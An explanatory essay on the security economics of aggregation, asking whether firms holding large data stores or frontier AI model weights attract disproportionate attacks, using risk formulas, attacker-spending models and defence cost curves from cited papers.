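# Are AI Systems That Concentrate Data and Capability Disproportionate Targets for Attack?

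## What would make a target disproportionately attractive?

In information security, aggregation means keeping data or capability in one place, or behind one set of defences, when it could have been spread across several. Examples include a credit bureau with files on most of a country's adults, a cloud provider that runs email for thousands of companies, and an AI company that keeps its users' conversations and its best model on its own systems. Security writers often warn that aggregation attracts more attacks than the holder can fend off.

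One store of 100 million records looks like a better target than a hundred stores of one million each, because a thief would have to study and break into all hundred to get as many records. If every store were equally secure, a break-in at the large one would yield a hundred times as much for the same effort. But a company with 100 million records can usually afford better security than a company with one million, so whether the large store is a disproportionately attractive target depends mostly on how much harder it is to break into.

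Besides records, AI companies hold the weights of their models. An AI model turns inputs into outputs by arithmetic on its weights, a very long list of numbers that it learns from data (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Anyone with the file of weights and enough computing power can run the model. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on hiding weights in the memory of the chips that run them, notes that this compact file is the product of months of engineering and a very large computing bill, and that a competitor could put it to work at almost no further cost. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, puts the cost of training a frontier model in the hundreds of millions of dollars and adds that a thief with the weights could strip out the model's safeguards and pass the result on.

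Such a theft is usually called exfiltration, which means copying data out of the systems where its owner means it to stay. The original remains in place, so the owner may not notice. Some developers publish their weights for anyone to download, which makes the model "open-weight", as *Beyond the Binary* (2026) explains. Those weights don't need to be stolen, so the concern is with closed models, chiefly frontier models, which are at or near the highest capability of their time. AGORA's copy of California's SB 53 (2025), a law on large AI developers, defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later modifications. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) uses capability instead of a fixed threshold because the frontier moves. Capability is probably the better criterion for a study of theft, since a thief presumably wants what rivals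 cannot already download.

### Threat, vulnerability and impact

"Attractive" can mean several things, and a standard decomposition helps to keep them apart. Geer, Jardine and Leverett (2020), in *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk*, treat risk as a product:

risk = threat × vulnerability × impact

Threat is the chance that someone attacks an organisation in a given period. Vulnerability is the chance that the attack succeeds, and impact is the harm if it does, measured in dollars, hours of downtime or some other unit. An organisation with a 50 percent chance of attack this year, a 10 percent chance that the attack succeeds and $2 million in harm if it does has an expected loss of $100,000.

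Geer and colleagues argue that concentration affects threat, vulnerability and impact. It changes who gets targeted, because big platforms attract some attacks that would otherwise have fallen on smaller organisations, which benefit as a result. They argue that concentration can also make the whole system more vulnerable. A small firm sometimes does well to hand its security to a large provider, but the large provider faces so many attempts that even a good defence may eventually fail. On impact, they argue that the failure of a major hub does far more damage than a failure in a dispersed system, because so much else depends on the hub.

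Geer and colleagues claim only that concentration tends to have these effects. They chose their cases largely for the richness of the data, and they say the cases do not show that the effects always occur. One consequence they list is that the value of breaching a system grows "supra-linearly" with its number of users. They also cite Metcalfe's law, which makes the value of a network proportional to the square of its size, so that ten times the users means roughly a hundred times the possible connections. But that law describes what a network is worth to its users and owner, which may differ from what a breach is worth to an attacker. A thief who sells card numbers by the thousand gets, at best, ten times the money for ten times the cards.

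Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objected to using the product formula to rank American infrastructure for protection against terrorism, partly because it ignores correlations between the factors. Suppose one firm holds a million records and faces a 10 percent chance of attack, another holds 100 million and faces a 90 percent chance, and an attack on either has a 10 percent chance of taking all its records. Multiplying the average threat, vulnerability and impact gives an expected loss of about 2.5 million records per firm. Calculating each firm's expected loss and then averaging gives about 4.5 million. The results differ because the firm more likely to be attacked also has more to lose, as claimed in the aggregation argument.

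Cox also objected that an intelligent attacker adapts. Strengthening one site changes the attacker's choice of site, so the defender cannot estimate threat once and hold it fixed. Cox preferred models in which the defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence and chooses a defence accordingly. The product remains useful for sorting evidence, provided nobody treats its three terms as independent.

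### Three claims that travel together

When someone says that a large store of data is a disproportionate target, they may mean any of the following:

- (a) Attackers go after larger holders more often.
- (b) Attackers spend more on each attack against a larger holder.
- (c) The expected loss per unit held rises with the amount held, because defence does not keep up.

Claim (a) is about threat. Claim (b) is about the effort behind an attack, which affects vulnerability because a better-funded attacker gets through the same defence more often. Claim (c) is about the whole product, divided by the size of the store, and only this claim would justify calling aggregation a mistake on security grounds. People keep gold in bank vaults, for example, even though vaults attract more ambitious burglars than kitchen drawers do.

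So (a) and (b) can both be true while (c) is false, if a large holder's defences cut the success rate, or limit what a successful intruder can reach, by enough to offset the extra attention. But size alone does not determine whether defence is stronger or weaker. Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) describes a model by the economist Hal Varian in which some kinds of security depend on the sum of everyone's efforts and others on the weakest link. Adding people makes a system more reliable in the first case and less reliable in the second. Software testing is closer to the first, while a single careless programmer can introduce the flaw that lets an attacker in.

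### Elasticity, and what to divide by

Economists compare the growth of two quantities using elasticity, the percentage by which the first rises when the second rises by one percent. An elasticity of 1 means the two grow in proportion. Above 1, the first grows faster than the second, and between 0 and 1 it still grows, but more slowly. If a quantity grows as size to the power 0.6, its elasticity with respect to size is 0.6.

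*The Extreme Risk of Personal Data Breaches & The Erosion of Privacy* (Wheatley, Maillart and Sornette, 2015) compared American-listed companies that had suffered data breaches with all American-listed companies, and found that breach frequency rose with market value to the power of about 0.6. A company with ten times the market value of another therefore suffered about four times as many breaches, or about 60 percent fewer per dollar of market value.

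The choice of denominator can greatly change the conclusion a reader draws. In an invented example, one company has a hundred times as many records as another.

| | Small holder | Large holder | Large ÷ small |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records held | 1 million | 100 million | 100 |
| Annual revenue | $5 million | $1 billion | 200 |
| Attacks a year | 10 | 200 | 20 |
| Attacker's spending per attack | $1,000 | $5,000 | 5 |
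| Chance that an attack succeeds | 1% | 0.5% | 0.5 |
| Breaches a year | 0.1 | 1 | 10 |
| Records lost per breach | 200,000 | 2 million | 10 |
| Records lost a year, per organisation | 20,000 | 2 million | 100 |
| Records lost a year, per 1,000 held | 20 | 20 | 1 |
| Records lost a year, per $1,000 of revenue | 4 | 2 | 0.5 |

Claims (a) and (b) hold here because the large company faces twenty times as many attacks, each with five times as much money behind it. It also has ten times as many breaches and loses a hundred times as many records, so a newspaper could fairly call it the worst offender in its industry. But claim (c) is false, because a customer's record is exactly as safe with either company, and the large company does better per dollar of revenue.

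The same table gives "keeping up" a definite meaning. When quantities multiply, their elasticities add, so claim (c) is true whenever

threat elasticity + vulnerability elasticity + impact elasticity > 1

with each elasticity taken against the amount held, and with threat counted as attacks a year. In the table the three are about 0.65, −0.15 and 0.5, which sum to 1. The large company's defence keeps up, but only just, and it does so mainly because an intruder there gets away with 2 percent of the records instead of 20 percent.

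Suppose instead that every breach takes all the records a company holds. The number of attacks and their success rates stay the same, but the impact elasticity becomes 1 and the sum 1.5. A record at the large company is now ten times as likely to be stolen in a given year, so claim (c) is true. In this case, the risk to each record stays level only if the success rate falls as fast as the attacks multiply. Model weights look closer to this case than customer records do, since their value lies in a complete, working model. *CloakLM* also points out that a company serving a model to the public must run it across rented chips and shared data centres, so the complete model may be present at many sites at once.

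The two exponents that Wheatley and colleagues report can be added in the same way. The size of the largest breaches (the ninetieth percentile) rose with market value to the power 0.66, up to about $10 billion, and then levelled off. Adding the 0.6 exponent for frequency gives about 1.26 below $10 billion and about 0.6 above it, which would mean that records lost in big breaches grow faster than market value among mid-sized firms and more slowly among the largest. This is a rough calculation, since a ninetieth percentile is not an average. It also cannot settle claim (c), because market value is not a count of records.

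Harm may not be proportional to records, either. Geer and colleagues cite industry figures in which the median breach confined to one organisation cost $77,200 and the median breach that spread to others cost $999,500, about thirteen times as much. The spreading breaches affected eight downstream organisations for each one where they began. Dividing the $999,500 among all nine gives roughly $111,000 per victim, which is only about 44 percent more than the confined breach but still means that harm was more than proportional to the number of victims.

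### What would count as evidence

Claim (a) would be supported if the number of attempted attacks, including failures, rose with what an organisation holds. Breach counts are a poor substitute because they include only attacks that worked, so a high count may reflect heavy attack or weak defence. They also depend on reporting, and Wheatley and colleagues had no size for almost 40 percent of the events in their data. If attempts followed the number of exposed machines regardless of what was on them, that would count against (a) as a claim about prizes. Anderson's account of malware fits this pattern, since most malware writers targeted Windows through the 2000s and 2010s because there were more Windows machines to infect. Geer and colleagues note that some attackers choose a technology, such as devices with default passwords, rather than a victim. They lean towards explaining even the 2017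 breach at the credit bureau Equifax as opportunistic, though they add that reports of Chinese state involvement complicate this explanation.

Testing claim (b) requires evidence of how much money and effort attackers spend. Evidence that attackers use previously unknown software flaws, or months of preparation, mainly against large holders would support the claim. Evidence that they use the same cheap phishing kits and old flaws against holders of every size would count against it. The record probably overrepresents inexpensive attacks. Anderson reports that working attacks on some phones sell for a million dollars or more, and supposes that attackers use some flaws only once, against high-value targets, so that defenders never learn of them.

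Claim (c) needs more evidence than the other claims but has the least. Testing it requires knowing how much each organisation held and how much it lost, including organisations that were not breached, and companies seldom publish how much they hold. Researchers use revenue, staff or market value instead, which is one form of what Geer and colleagues call "problems of the denominator". The claim would gain support if larger stores lost a larger share of their contents, and more so if the success rate per attack also did not fall as attacks multiplied. A share that stayed flat or fell as stores grew would count against it, even if the largest holders topped every list of the worst breaches.

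Disproportion is even harder to measure for model weights. There are too few frontier developers to estimate an elasticity, and a set of weights has no records to divide by, so the denominator has to be something like the cost of training. Thefts may also go unreported, because SB 53 requires frontier developers to tell the state about exfiltration of a frontier model's weights only if it "results in death or bodily injury".

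## How does a bigger prize change what attackers spend?

Economists who model attacks on computer systems usually assume the attacker wants money and weighs the cost of an attack against the expected gain. The prize, V, is the gain from a successful attack, and the resistance, S, is the effort that a defence forces on the attacker. If V grows while S stays the same, the attacker may spend more on each attack (claim b), or more attackers may join in (claim a). Different models cover the two responses.

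### One attacker deciding how much to spend

Brolley, Cimon and Riordan (2020), in *Efficient Cyber Risk*, model a hacker who tries to steal clients' assets from a financial platform, such as a cryptocurrency exchange. If the hacker spends a on the attack, the chance of success is

1 − exp(−a/S)

where exp(−a/S) is the chance of failure, and S combines the security the platform starts with and the security it buys. Spending an amount equal to S gives a 63 percent chance of success. Spending twice that gives 86 percent, and no amount gives certainty. Brolley and colleagues chose this curve because it resembles a run of separate attempts, such as phishing emails to many employees, any one of which may let the hacker in.

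Each further dollar buys less than the one before, because it helps only if everything so far has failed. After the hacker has spent a, the next dollar adds about exp(−a/S)/S to the chance of success, which is worth V × exp(−a/S)/S. The hacker does best to keep spending until that value falls to one dollar. At that point exp(−a/S) equals S/V, so the attack fails with probability S/V and succeeds with probability 1 − S/V. Solving for a gives

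a* = S × ln(V/S) if V is greater than S, and 0 otherwise

where ln is the natural logarithm. The zero is a deterrence threshold. When V is below S, even the first dollar brings back less than a dollar, so the hacker leaves the platform alone.

With S set to 1, the formulas give these results:

| Prize (V) | Hacker's spending | Spending ÷ prize | Chance of success | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
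| 1 | 0 | 0% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 35% | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | 1.39 | 35% | 0.75 | 3 |
| 8 | 2.08 | 26% | 0.875 | 7 |

The platform's expected loss is the prize times the chance of success, which simplifies to V − S. As the prize goes from 2 to 8, the hacker spends three times as much and the expected loss rises sevenfold. Spending doubles when the prize first doubles, but it grows more slowly than the prize once V passes about 2.7 times S. The expected loss always grows faster than the prize, but the two grow at nearly the same rate when V is large because the chance of success cannot go above 1.

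Claim (c) therefore holds in this model as long as S stays fixed. The elasticities of vulnerability and impact add up to 2 at a prize of 2, 1.33 at a prize of 4 and 1.14 at a prize of 8. Growth does most of its damage early, when a holder first becomes worth attacking, because a platform that already expects to lose 87.5 percent of its prize can't lose much more per dollar held.

The hacker in this model never spends more than about 37 percent of the prize. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) finds the same ceiling in a related model, and calls the defensive effort that makes any attack unprofitable the "Price of Deterrence". The attacker spends most against moderately strong defences, since a weak system takes little effort to break and a very strong one isn't worth attacking. With a prize of 8, doubling the defence strength S from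 1 to 2 raises the hacker's spending from 2.08 to 2.77, while the chance of success falls from 0.875 to 0.75. So evidence that attackers spend heavily on large holders, which would support claim (b), could partly reflect good defences.

These numbers depend on the curve. *Cyber security and ransomware in financial markets* (Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues, 2022) uses a different one, in which the chance of success is a/(a + S), the attacker's share of both sides' total effort. The attacker's best spending is then √(S × V) − S, and the chance of success is 1 − √(S/V). For prizes of 2, 4 and 8 with S at 1, spending is 0.41, 1 and 1.83, and the chance of success is 0.29, 0.50 and 0.65. The threshold is still V = S, and the expected loss still grows faster than the prize.

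The two curves give very different spending when the prize is enormous compared with the resistance. At a prize of 1,000, spending is 6.9 on the first curve and 30.6 on the second. There is very little data to choose between them, so a forecast of how much an attacker would spend on a very large prize is partly a guess about which curve applies. The forecast that such an attack would probably succeed is safer, since the chance of success is above 96 percent on both curves if resistance has not grown at all.

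A similar square-root rule appears in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (Majumdar and Chavan, 2026), which models attacks on AI systems. The defender invests in finding flaws before attackers do and in repairing the system after a compromise. The attacker sees both investments and then decides how hard to search for a flaw. The attacker's optimal effort rises with the square root of the prize, but it drops to zero once the defender's rate of discovery times its rate of repair passes a threshold set by the prize and the cost of attack. Fast repair deters attacks in this model because it shortens the time an intruder has to profit. That seems right for an attacker who hijacks an AI assistant and wants to keep using it, but fast repair would do less against one who only needs access once, to copy a file.

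### Many attackers deciding whether to attack

A large holder may also draw more attackers. De Cornière and Taylor (2024), in *A Model of Information Security and Competition*, model hackers whose costs of attacking differ. These costs include effort and the risk of getting caught. A firm has n customers and has repaired a share σ of the flaws in its system, so each attack succeeds with probability 1 − σ. A successful hacker gains h per customer. A hacker attacks if the expected gain, h(1 − σ)n, exceeds that hacker's cost.

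De Cornière and Taylor assume that hackers' costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The number of attacks is then h(1 − σ)n, and the number of successful ones is h(1 − σ)²n. The factor (1 − σ) is squared in the second formula because protection discourages some attacks and stops others.

Suppose there are 1,000 hackers whose costs run evenly from nothing to $1 million, so that each extra $1,000 of expected gain brings in one more. A firm has 100,000 customers worth $1 each to a thief and has fixed 90 percent of its flaws, so one attack in ten succeeds. The expected gain from an attack is $10,000, so ten hackers attack and one succeeds. If the firm doubles to 200,000 customers, the expected gain is $20,000, so twenty attack and two succeed. Each customer's record is now stolen twice instead of once, and the expected number of thefts of individual records rises from 100,000 to 400,000.

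Doubling the number of customers has doubled each customer's risk and quadrupled the total loss. In the terms used earlier, the threat elasticity is 1, the vulnerability elasticity is 0 and the impact elasticity is 1, for a sum of 2. To return each customer's risk to its original level, the firm would have to cut the share of flaws it leaves unfixed from 10 percent to about 7 percent.

When two firms' products are close substitutes, de Cornière and Taylor find stable outcomes in which one firm wins more customers, charges less and invests more in security than its rival. That firm still suffers more breaches because it attracts more hackers.

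The exact doubling comes from the even spread of costs. If most capable hackers already find the smaller firm worth attacking, the larger prize will attract few new ones. If many have costs just above the current gain, a modest increase in the gain could attract many more. But claim (c) needs only some increase in attacks, because the model assumes that defence doesn't change (σ is fixed) and that every breach exposes all customers. Much of the result therefore follows from those two assumptions.

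There is no sharp deterrence threshold here either, because some hackers have costs close to zero, so a firm with any unfixed flaws gets some attacks. That looks more like what usually happens on the internet than Brolley and colleagues' model, in which there are no attacks below the threshold. Their result is more plausible for a single, expensive operation.

### What a thief would pay for a way in

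In *How Much Security is Enough to Stop a Thief?*, Schechter and Smith (2003) ask how hard a system must be to break into before theft becomes unprofitable. They measure security by the cost of finding and exploiting a new flaw, and compare that cost with what a thief would earn from the resulting exploit (a working method of breaking in).

Their thief uses the same exploit on one victim after another until the defenders notice how it works and repair the flaw. Each theft brings in the chance of success times the loot, minus the chance of conviction times the fine. If each use has a 10 percent chance of exposing the exploit, the thief can expect to use it ten times. The exploit is therefore worth

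(chance of success × loot − chance of conviction × fine) ÷ chance of exposure

A thief who has a 50 percent chance of stealing $100,000 and a 1 percent chance of being convicted and fined $1 million earns $40,000 per attempt on average, and the exploit is worth $400,000. A system that costs more than that to break is safe from this thief. Doubling the loot more than doubles the exploit's value, to $900,000, because the expected fine stays the same. Doubling the chance of exposure cuts the value to $200,000, and halving the chance of success cuts it to $150,000.

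The loot in this formula comes from every organisation that runs the same system. Schechter and Smith warn that an organisation can't call itself safe just because breaking its software would cost more than its own data would fetch. This weakens the contrast between one store of 100 million records and a hundred stores of one million. If all hundred run the same flawed software, a thief can pay for the flaw once and use it on every store, so the separate stores may together be close to a single prize.

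Stealing from many small stores differs from stealing from one large one because each extra theft adds risk. Schechter and Smith also consider a thief who uses an automated tool to attack many victims at once, and who loses everything if any one attack fails. If the targets are equally valuable and each adds 1 percentage point to the risk of losing everything, the thief gains most by attacking about 50. If each adds a tenth of a point, the best number is about 500. Identical defences keep the added risk low, because a tool that gets past one will probably get past the next. Varied defences and quick sharing of information about attacks raise that risk.

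Insiders and competitors don't fit this pattern, as Schechter and Smith point out. An insider usually commits one crime against one employer, so it makes sense to compare the loot from that crime with the cost of breaking in. A competitor also cares about a particular victim and has less need to spread the cost of an exploit over many. It may look for weaknesses in how that victim has set up its systems, even if they would be useless elsewhere. A thief who wants one company's model weights is probably more like a competitor than a serial burglar.

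### Why the largest targets may not suffer most

In the calculations so far, the large holder mostly has the same defences as the small one. *Cyber Risk in General Equilibrium* (Baksy and Caratelli, 2026) models firms of every size choosing their own security and attackers choosing which size of firm to target.

In Baksy and Caratelli's model, an attacker first pays a fixed cost to search for firms of a chosen size. The chance of finding one depends on how many such firms there are and how many other attackers are looking for them. When the attacker finds a firm, it sees how strong the firm's defences are and decides how many resources to commit, up to a limit called attack capacity. The chance of success depends on the gap between the strength of the attack and that of the defence. A successful attacker takes a share of the firm's output, which is 27.5 percent in the version fitted to the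 American economy.

In the model, attackers keep joining the search for firms of each size until the expected return only just covers the cost of searching. Small firms offer too little to cover that cost. Large firms offer plenty but spend heavily on defence, with the largest in the fitted model putting about 0.44 percent of their workforce into security. Mid-sized firms offer enough to be worth attacking and are easier to breach than large ones. The model therefore predicts that the risk of attack follows an inverse U as firm size increases, peaking among mid-sized firms.

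If this is right, claim (a) holds only up to a point, because the best-defended firms are poor targets despite the prize. Baksy and Caratelli offer breach data in support, though they warn that reporting is incomplete.

The right-hand side of the inverse U depends on how much an attacker can commit. When Baksy and Caratelli raise attack capacity to five times its starting level, attackers turn to the largest firms, and the chance of a successful attack rises mainly for those firms. Making targets easier to find raises the risk for small and mid-sized firms as well. Presumably, cheap automated scanning would resemble easier search, and a well-funded intelligence service would resemble higher capacity.

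In Brolley and colleagues' formula, a stronger defence helps much more against a hacker with a spending limit. If the prize is 8 and the hacker can spend no more than 1, doubling S from 1 to 2 cuts the chance of success from 63 to 39 percent. A hacker with no limit responds to the stronger defence by spending more, so the same doubling cuts the chance only from 87.5 to 75 percent. Large holders can stay ahead of attackers who have run out of money, but it is much harder to stay ahead of those who can keep spending for as long as the prize justifies it. A frontier developer that expects attacks only from criminals might take some comfort from the inverse U, but one that expects attacks from a state probably shouldn't.

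### Which assumptions change the result?

Brolley and colleagues, like de Cornière and Taylor, assume that the hacker knows the size of the prize. A hacker who can't tell apart two platforms with prizes of 2 and 8, both with S at 1, would treat each as holding the average prize of 5. The hacker would spend 1.61 on each and succeed 80 percent of the time. Both platforms would then expect to lose the same share of what they hold, so claims (b) and (c) would both fail. The larger platform would do slightly better than against an informed hacker, who would succeed 87.5 percent of the time, and the smaller one would do much worse.

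There is some evidence that attackers price targets by size. De Cornière and Taylor report that a flaw in the Firefox browser had about 20 percent of the market value of a similar flaw in the more popular Chrome. But those are prices for attacks on widely used software, and a buyer can easily look up how many people use a browser. The contents of a particular company's database are harder to judge from outside.

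Whether attackers can see the defences matters less for the effect of size, but it changes what the defences achieve. Defences stop break-ins either way, but they discourage attempts only if attackers can see them. Suppose the firm with 100,000 customers halves its unfixed flaws to 5 percent. If hackers can see this, five attack instead of ten, and the expected number of successes falls from 1 to 0.25. If they still believe the old figure, ten attack and the expected number is 0.5.

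The deterrence threshold depends on attack costs being linear, meaning that each unit of effort costs the same. Brolley and colleagues defend this assumption by arguing that hackers often stay small to avoid the police and put their resources into more attempts instead of more sophisticated ones. If effort instead costs almost nothing at first and becomes steadily more expensive, with a total cost of half the effort squared, then with S at 1 the chance of success for prizes of 2, 4 and 8 is 57, 70 and 80 percent. A bigger prize still makes success more likely, though less steeply than with linear costs, and no prize is too small to attract an attack.

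A fixed cost has the opposite effect. If the hacker must pay 1 before starting, perhaps to find a new flaw, an attack becomes worthwhile only when the prize exceeds about 3.15, compared with 1 when there is no fixed cost. At that point, the hacker spends enough to have a 68 percent chance of success. A growing holder could therefore see no serious attacks for years and then face one that will probably work, even if its security hasn't changed. For a company whose holdings are growing quickly, a history without serious attacks is therefore weak evidence of safety.

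The last assumption is that the thief's gain grows in proportion to what the victim holds. Ahnert, Brolley and colleagues (2022) note in *Cyber Risk and Security Investment*, a revised version of their ransomware paper, that a thief often can't take everything. Banks limit how much a customer can transfer in a day, so a hacker inside an account gets only part of the balance. At a cryptocurrency exchange, the whole amount may be at risk. Transfer limits weaken claim (c) because they cap both the reward for attacking a large account and the loss if the attack works.

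Personal data are different because a thief may copy a whole database but struggle to sell it all. Suppose the prize grows only with the square root of the number of records, so that doubling the prize takes four times as many records. With S at 1, raising the prize from 2 to 4 still increases the chance of success from 50 to 75 percent. If a successful thief copies everything, the expected number of records lost rises sixfold. Claim (c) still holds, in a weaker form, even though the thief's gain grows much more slowly than the number of people harmed.

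Some attackers don't need to sell what they steal. Ahnert and colleagues suggest in an earlier version of their paper that the prize could include benefits other than money, particularly for state-sponsored attackers. The formulas still apply, but V then has no market price, and a defender who estimates it from the price of stolen data on criminal markets could set the deterrence threshold far too low.

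## Can a defender's security keep pace with what it holds?

In most of the calculations above, the prize grew while the defence stayed the same. Whether a growing company can buy enough security to keep up depends on how steeply the cost of resisting attacks rises, and economists have made very different assumptions about that.

### Three ways to price protection

In Brolley and colleagues' model, the hacker succeeds with probability 1 − S/V, where S is the platform's security and V is the value of the prize. If the prize doubles, the platform must double its security to keep that probability unchanged. The price of each unit of security rises in proportion to the number of units that platforms buy, as it might if they were all bidding for the same few specialists. The total bill therefore grows with the square of the amount bought, so twice as much security costs four times as much.

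Each platform also starts with one free unit of security, which makes the early rise in cost even steeper. With a prize of 4, a platform needs S = 2 to hold the hacker to a 50 percent chance of success, so it buys one unit for 0.5. With a prize of 8, it needs S = 4, so it buys three units for 4.5, nine times as much. For much larger prizes, the free unit hardly matters, and the cost multiple from doubling the prize falls towards four.

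Brolley and colleagues then let the client choose how much to pay the platform, which buys security only to protect its fee. If the client entrusts the platform with assets worth Q and a successful hacker can steal a share r of them, the prize is rQ. When r is 0.5, the free security deters the hacker until Q reaches 2. Between 2 and 6, the client pays enough for the platform to deter the hacker. Once Q exceeds (1 + r)/r², which is 6 here, full deterrence costs the client more than it is worth, and attacks begin.

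The hacker then succeeds 25 percent of the time at Q = 12 and 37.5 percent at Q = 24, and the rate approaches but never reaches 50 percent as Q grows. A dollar is at greater risk in a larger holding, consistent with claim (c), but the risk levels off because the platform buys more security as the prize grows. The exact threshold of 6 has little practical meaning, since the client's fee there equals the whole value of the transaction.

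De Cornière and Taylor's model suggests that keeping pace with a growing customer base can be inexpensive. In the model, a firm pays kσ²/2 to fix a share σ of its flaws, where k sets the general level of costs, and each customer's risk is proportional to (1 − σ)²n, where n is the number of customers. If n doubles, the share of unfixed flaws has to fall by a factor of √2 to leave that risk unchanged. A firm that had fixed 60 percent of its flaws would need to fix about 72 percent. Its security costs would rise from 0.18k to 0.26k, a factor of about 1.4, so it would spend less per customer than before.

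Both cost formulas contain a square, so their results must differ because of what is squared. S has no upper limit, while σ, the share of flaws fixed, can't exceed 1. Under the formula with σ, a firm that fixes every flaw pays k/2, only about 2.8 times what it would pay to fix 60 percent, and nobody can breach it however many customers it has. Fixing the last 1 percent of flaws costs only about 1.7 times as much as going from 59 to 60 percent. In practice, though, the flaws that survive years of testing are the hardest to find, and a firm can't tell when it has fixed the last one.

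This matters little in de Cornière and Taylor's study of competition between firms, which assumes costs high enough that no firm buys perfect security. But it is too favourable to the defender when the question is whether defence can keep up. If instead each halving of the unfixed share doubled the cost, a firm with a hundred times as many customers would need ten times the budget. If each halving quadrupled the cost, the budget would have to grow in proportion to the number of customers.

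*Digital Privacy* (Fainmesser, Galeotti and Momot, 2019) uses a curve between the other two. The rate of attack on users equals the amount of data stored divided by the level of protection. Every unit of protection costs the same, so a company that doubles its data must double its protection budget to keep the attack rate constant. In this model, storing more data means storing more about each person, so each attack also does more damage. Keeping a person's expected loss constant when the data doubles therefore takes four times the protection. If protection is expensive enough, the company is better off storing less data.

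The table shows how many times larger the security budget must be under each curve. The first column of results leaves out the free unit, and the last column starts from 60 percent of flaws fixed.

| Growth in what the company holds | Cost rises with the square of resistance | Cost rises in proportion to data | Cost depends on the share of flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4 | 2 | 1.4 |
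| 10 times | 100 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 100 times | 10,000 | 100 | 2.6 |

If a company's revenue and holdings both grow a hundredfold, the share of revenue it must spend on security rises a hundredfold under the square rule, stays the same under the proportional rule, and falls to about a fortieth of its earlier level if the company is only fixing flaws at de Cornière and Taylor's prices. These curves are all assumptions, not estimates from data. The proportional rule is probably the safest default. The square rule looks too steep because most firms can hire security staff without raising the market wage, and the flaw-fixing curve looks too low because the last flaws are hard to find.

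### Spending when the attacker doesn't respond

The best-known rule for how much to spend comes from Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. A firm has information that an attack would breach with probability v if the firm spent nothing more on security. Spending z lowers that probability to B(z). L is the chance of an attack multiplied by the firm's loss from a breach. The firm chooses z to maximise

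[v − B(z)] × L − z

which is the expected loss it avoids minus what it spends. It should stop when another dollar of security prevents only a dollar of expected loss.

Gordon and Loeb proved that, for two broad families of B, the best level of spending is always below 1/e, or about 37 percent, of vL, the expected loss without extra security. It is often much lower. In Brolley and colleagues' model, the same fraction of the prize capped the hacker's spending. Gordon and Loeb's proof assumes that security has no fixed cost, and they left open whether the bound holds for other families of B.

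One of their curves is B(z) = v/(1 + αz), for which the best spending is (√(vαL) − 1)/α. If v is 1 and α is 0.00001, the first $100,000 of spending halves the chance that an attack succeeds. A company with a 10 percent chance of attack and $4 million at stake has L = $400,000. It spends $100,000 and expects to lose $200,000 to attacks. A company with the same chance of attack and $16 million at stake spends $300,000, which cuts the chance that an attack succeeds to 25 percent, and expects to lose $400,000. The second company has four times as much at stake but expects to lose only twice as much, so claim (c) is false.

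That reassuring result depends on the model's main limit, which is that the attacker doesn't respond. Gordon and Loeb hold the chance of an attack fixed and let the firm influence only whether the attack succeeds. Suppose the larger prize instead makes an attack four times as likely, at 40 percent. The larger company now spends $700,000, cuts the success rate to 12.5 percent and expects to lose $800,000, exactly four times the smaller company's loss. It has kept pace, but by spending seven times as much to protect four times the value. It would fall behind if attackers also put more effort into each attempt.

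In Gordon and Loeb's other family, B(z) = v^(αz+1), very vulnerable information is so expensive to protect that the firm does best to spend nothing extra on protecting it. With the same α and L at $400,000, extra spending is worthwhile only if v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Gordon and Loeb give the example of a company's plan to sell one of its businesses, which so many people could leak that monitoring them all would cost too much. They also exclude potentially catastrophic losses and the protection of national assets, so the 37 percent rule is a poor guide to protecting anything whose theft might do that much harm.

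### Losses that fall on other people

L includes only the firm's own loss, but a theft of personal data also harms the people whose data is stolen. Suppose the total loss, including theirs, would be $1.6 million, and the firm bears a quarter of it. On the first curve above, the firm spends $100,000 on security instead of the $300,000 it would spend if it bore the whole loss, and the total expected loss is $800,000 instead of $400,000. This is the best choice for the firm, since more security would cost it more than it saved. The Council of Economic Advisers, in *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018), likewise warned that private firms may rationally underinvest because cyberattacks also harm others.

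De Cornière and Taylor find that well-informed customers can make security worse when firms compete on price. Customers who know that hackers prefer bigger firms are slower to move to whichever firm cuts its price, so neither firm gains much by cutting. Better security would make these customers quicker to switch, which would start a price war, so both firms have a reason to limit their security. If the hackers' gain, the cost of security and the losses to the firm and to each customer are all set to 1, the best σ for society is 0.6. Firms choose 0.4 when no customers pay attention to security and 0.33 when all of them do.

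Firms funded by advertising don't charge their users, so they can't compete by cutting prices. Better security helps them win careful users from rivals, and they may even spend too much on it.

A fine or a duty to compensate would shift more of the loss back to the firm. De Cornière and Taylor find that the best fine for firms that charge their customers exceeds those customers' losses, presumably because it also has to overcome the fear of a price war. For firms that rely on advertising, the best fine doesn't exceed the losses. These losses are also hard to measure. In Fainmesser and colleagues' model, the total harm attackers do to users is more than twice the direct damage, partly because people who fear misuse of their data use the service less.

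Uncompensated losses reduce security spending at firms of every size, so they support claim (c) only if the firm's share of the harm shrinks as the firm grows. That happens in the main version of de Cornière and Taylor's model, where the firm loses a fixed amount in a breach while customers' total losses grow with their number. Bankruptcy has a similar effect, because the owners of a company worth $1 billion can't lose more than that in a breach. Beyond some point, another million customers' records add to the harm but not to what the owners can lose.

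### Many attempts and many ways in

Size does help defenders. A large company can employ specialists whom a small one couldn't keep busy, and it sees more attacks. When one user of a large email service reports a malicious message, the provider can block it for everyone else. Geer and colleagues cite a test in which antivirus software stopped 62 percent of malware at first exposure and up to another 16.5 percent within a month, and they argue that a vendor watching more machines spots new malware sooner. Writing a filter costs about the same however many people it protects, so the flatter cost curves look right for this kind of work.

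However, a large holder must also survive more attempts. If each attempt has an independent 1 percent chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63 percent. To reduce that to 1 percent, the defence would have to stop about 9,999 of every 10,000 attempts instead of 99 of every 100.

This can undo the benefit of moving to a better-defended provider. Geer and colleagues compare a small organisation that stops 75 percent of attacks with a provider that stops 99.9 percent, and so fails 250 times less often per attack. If the small organisation would face one attack on its own, moving makes it safer only if the provider faces no more than 287.

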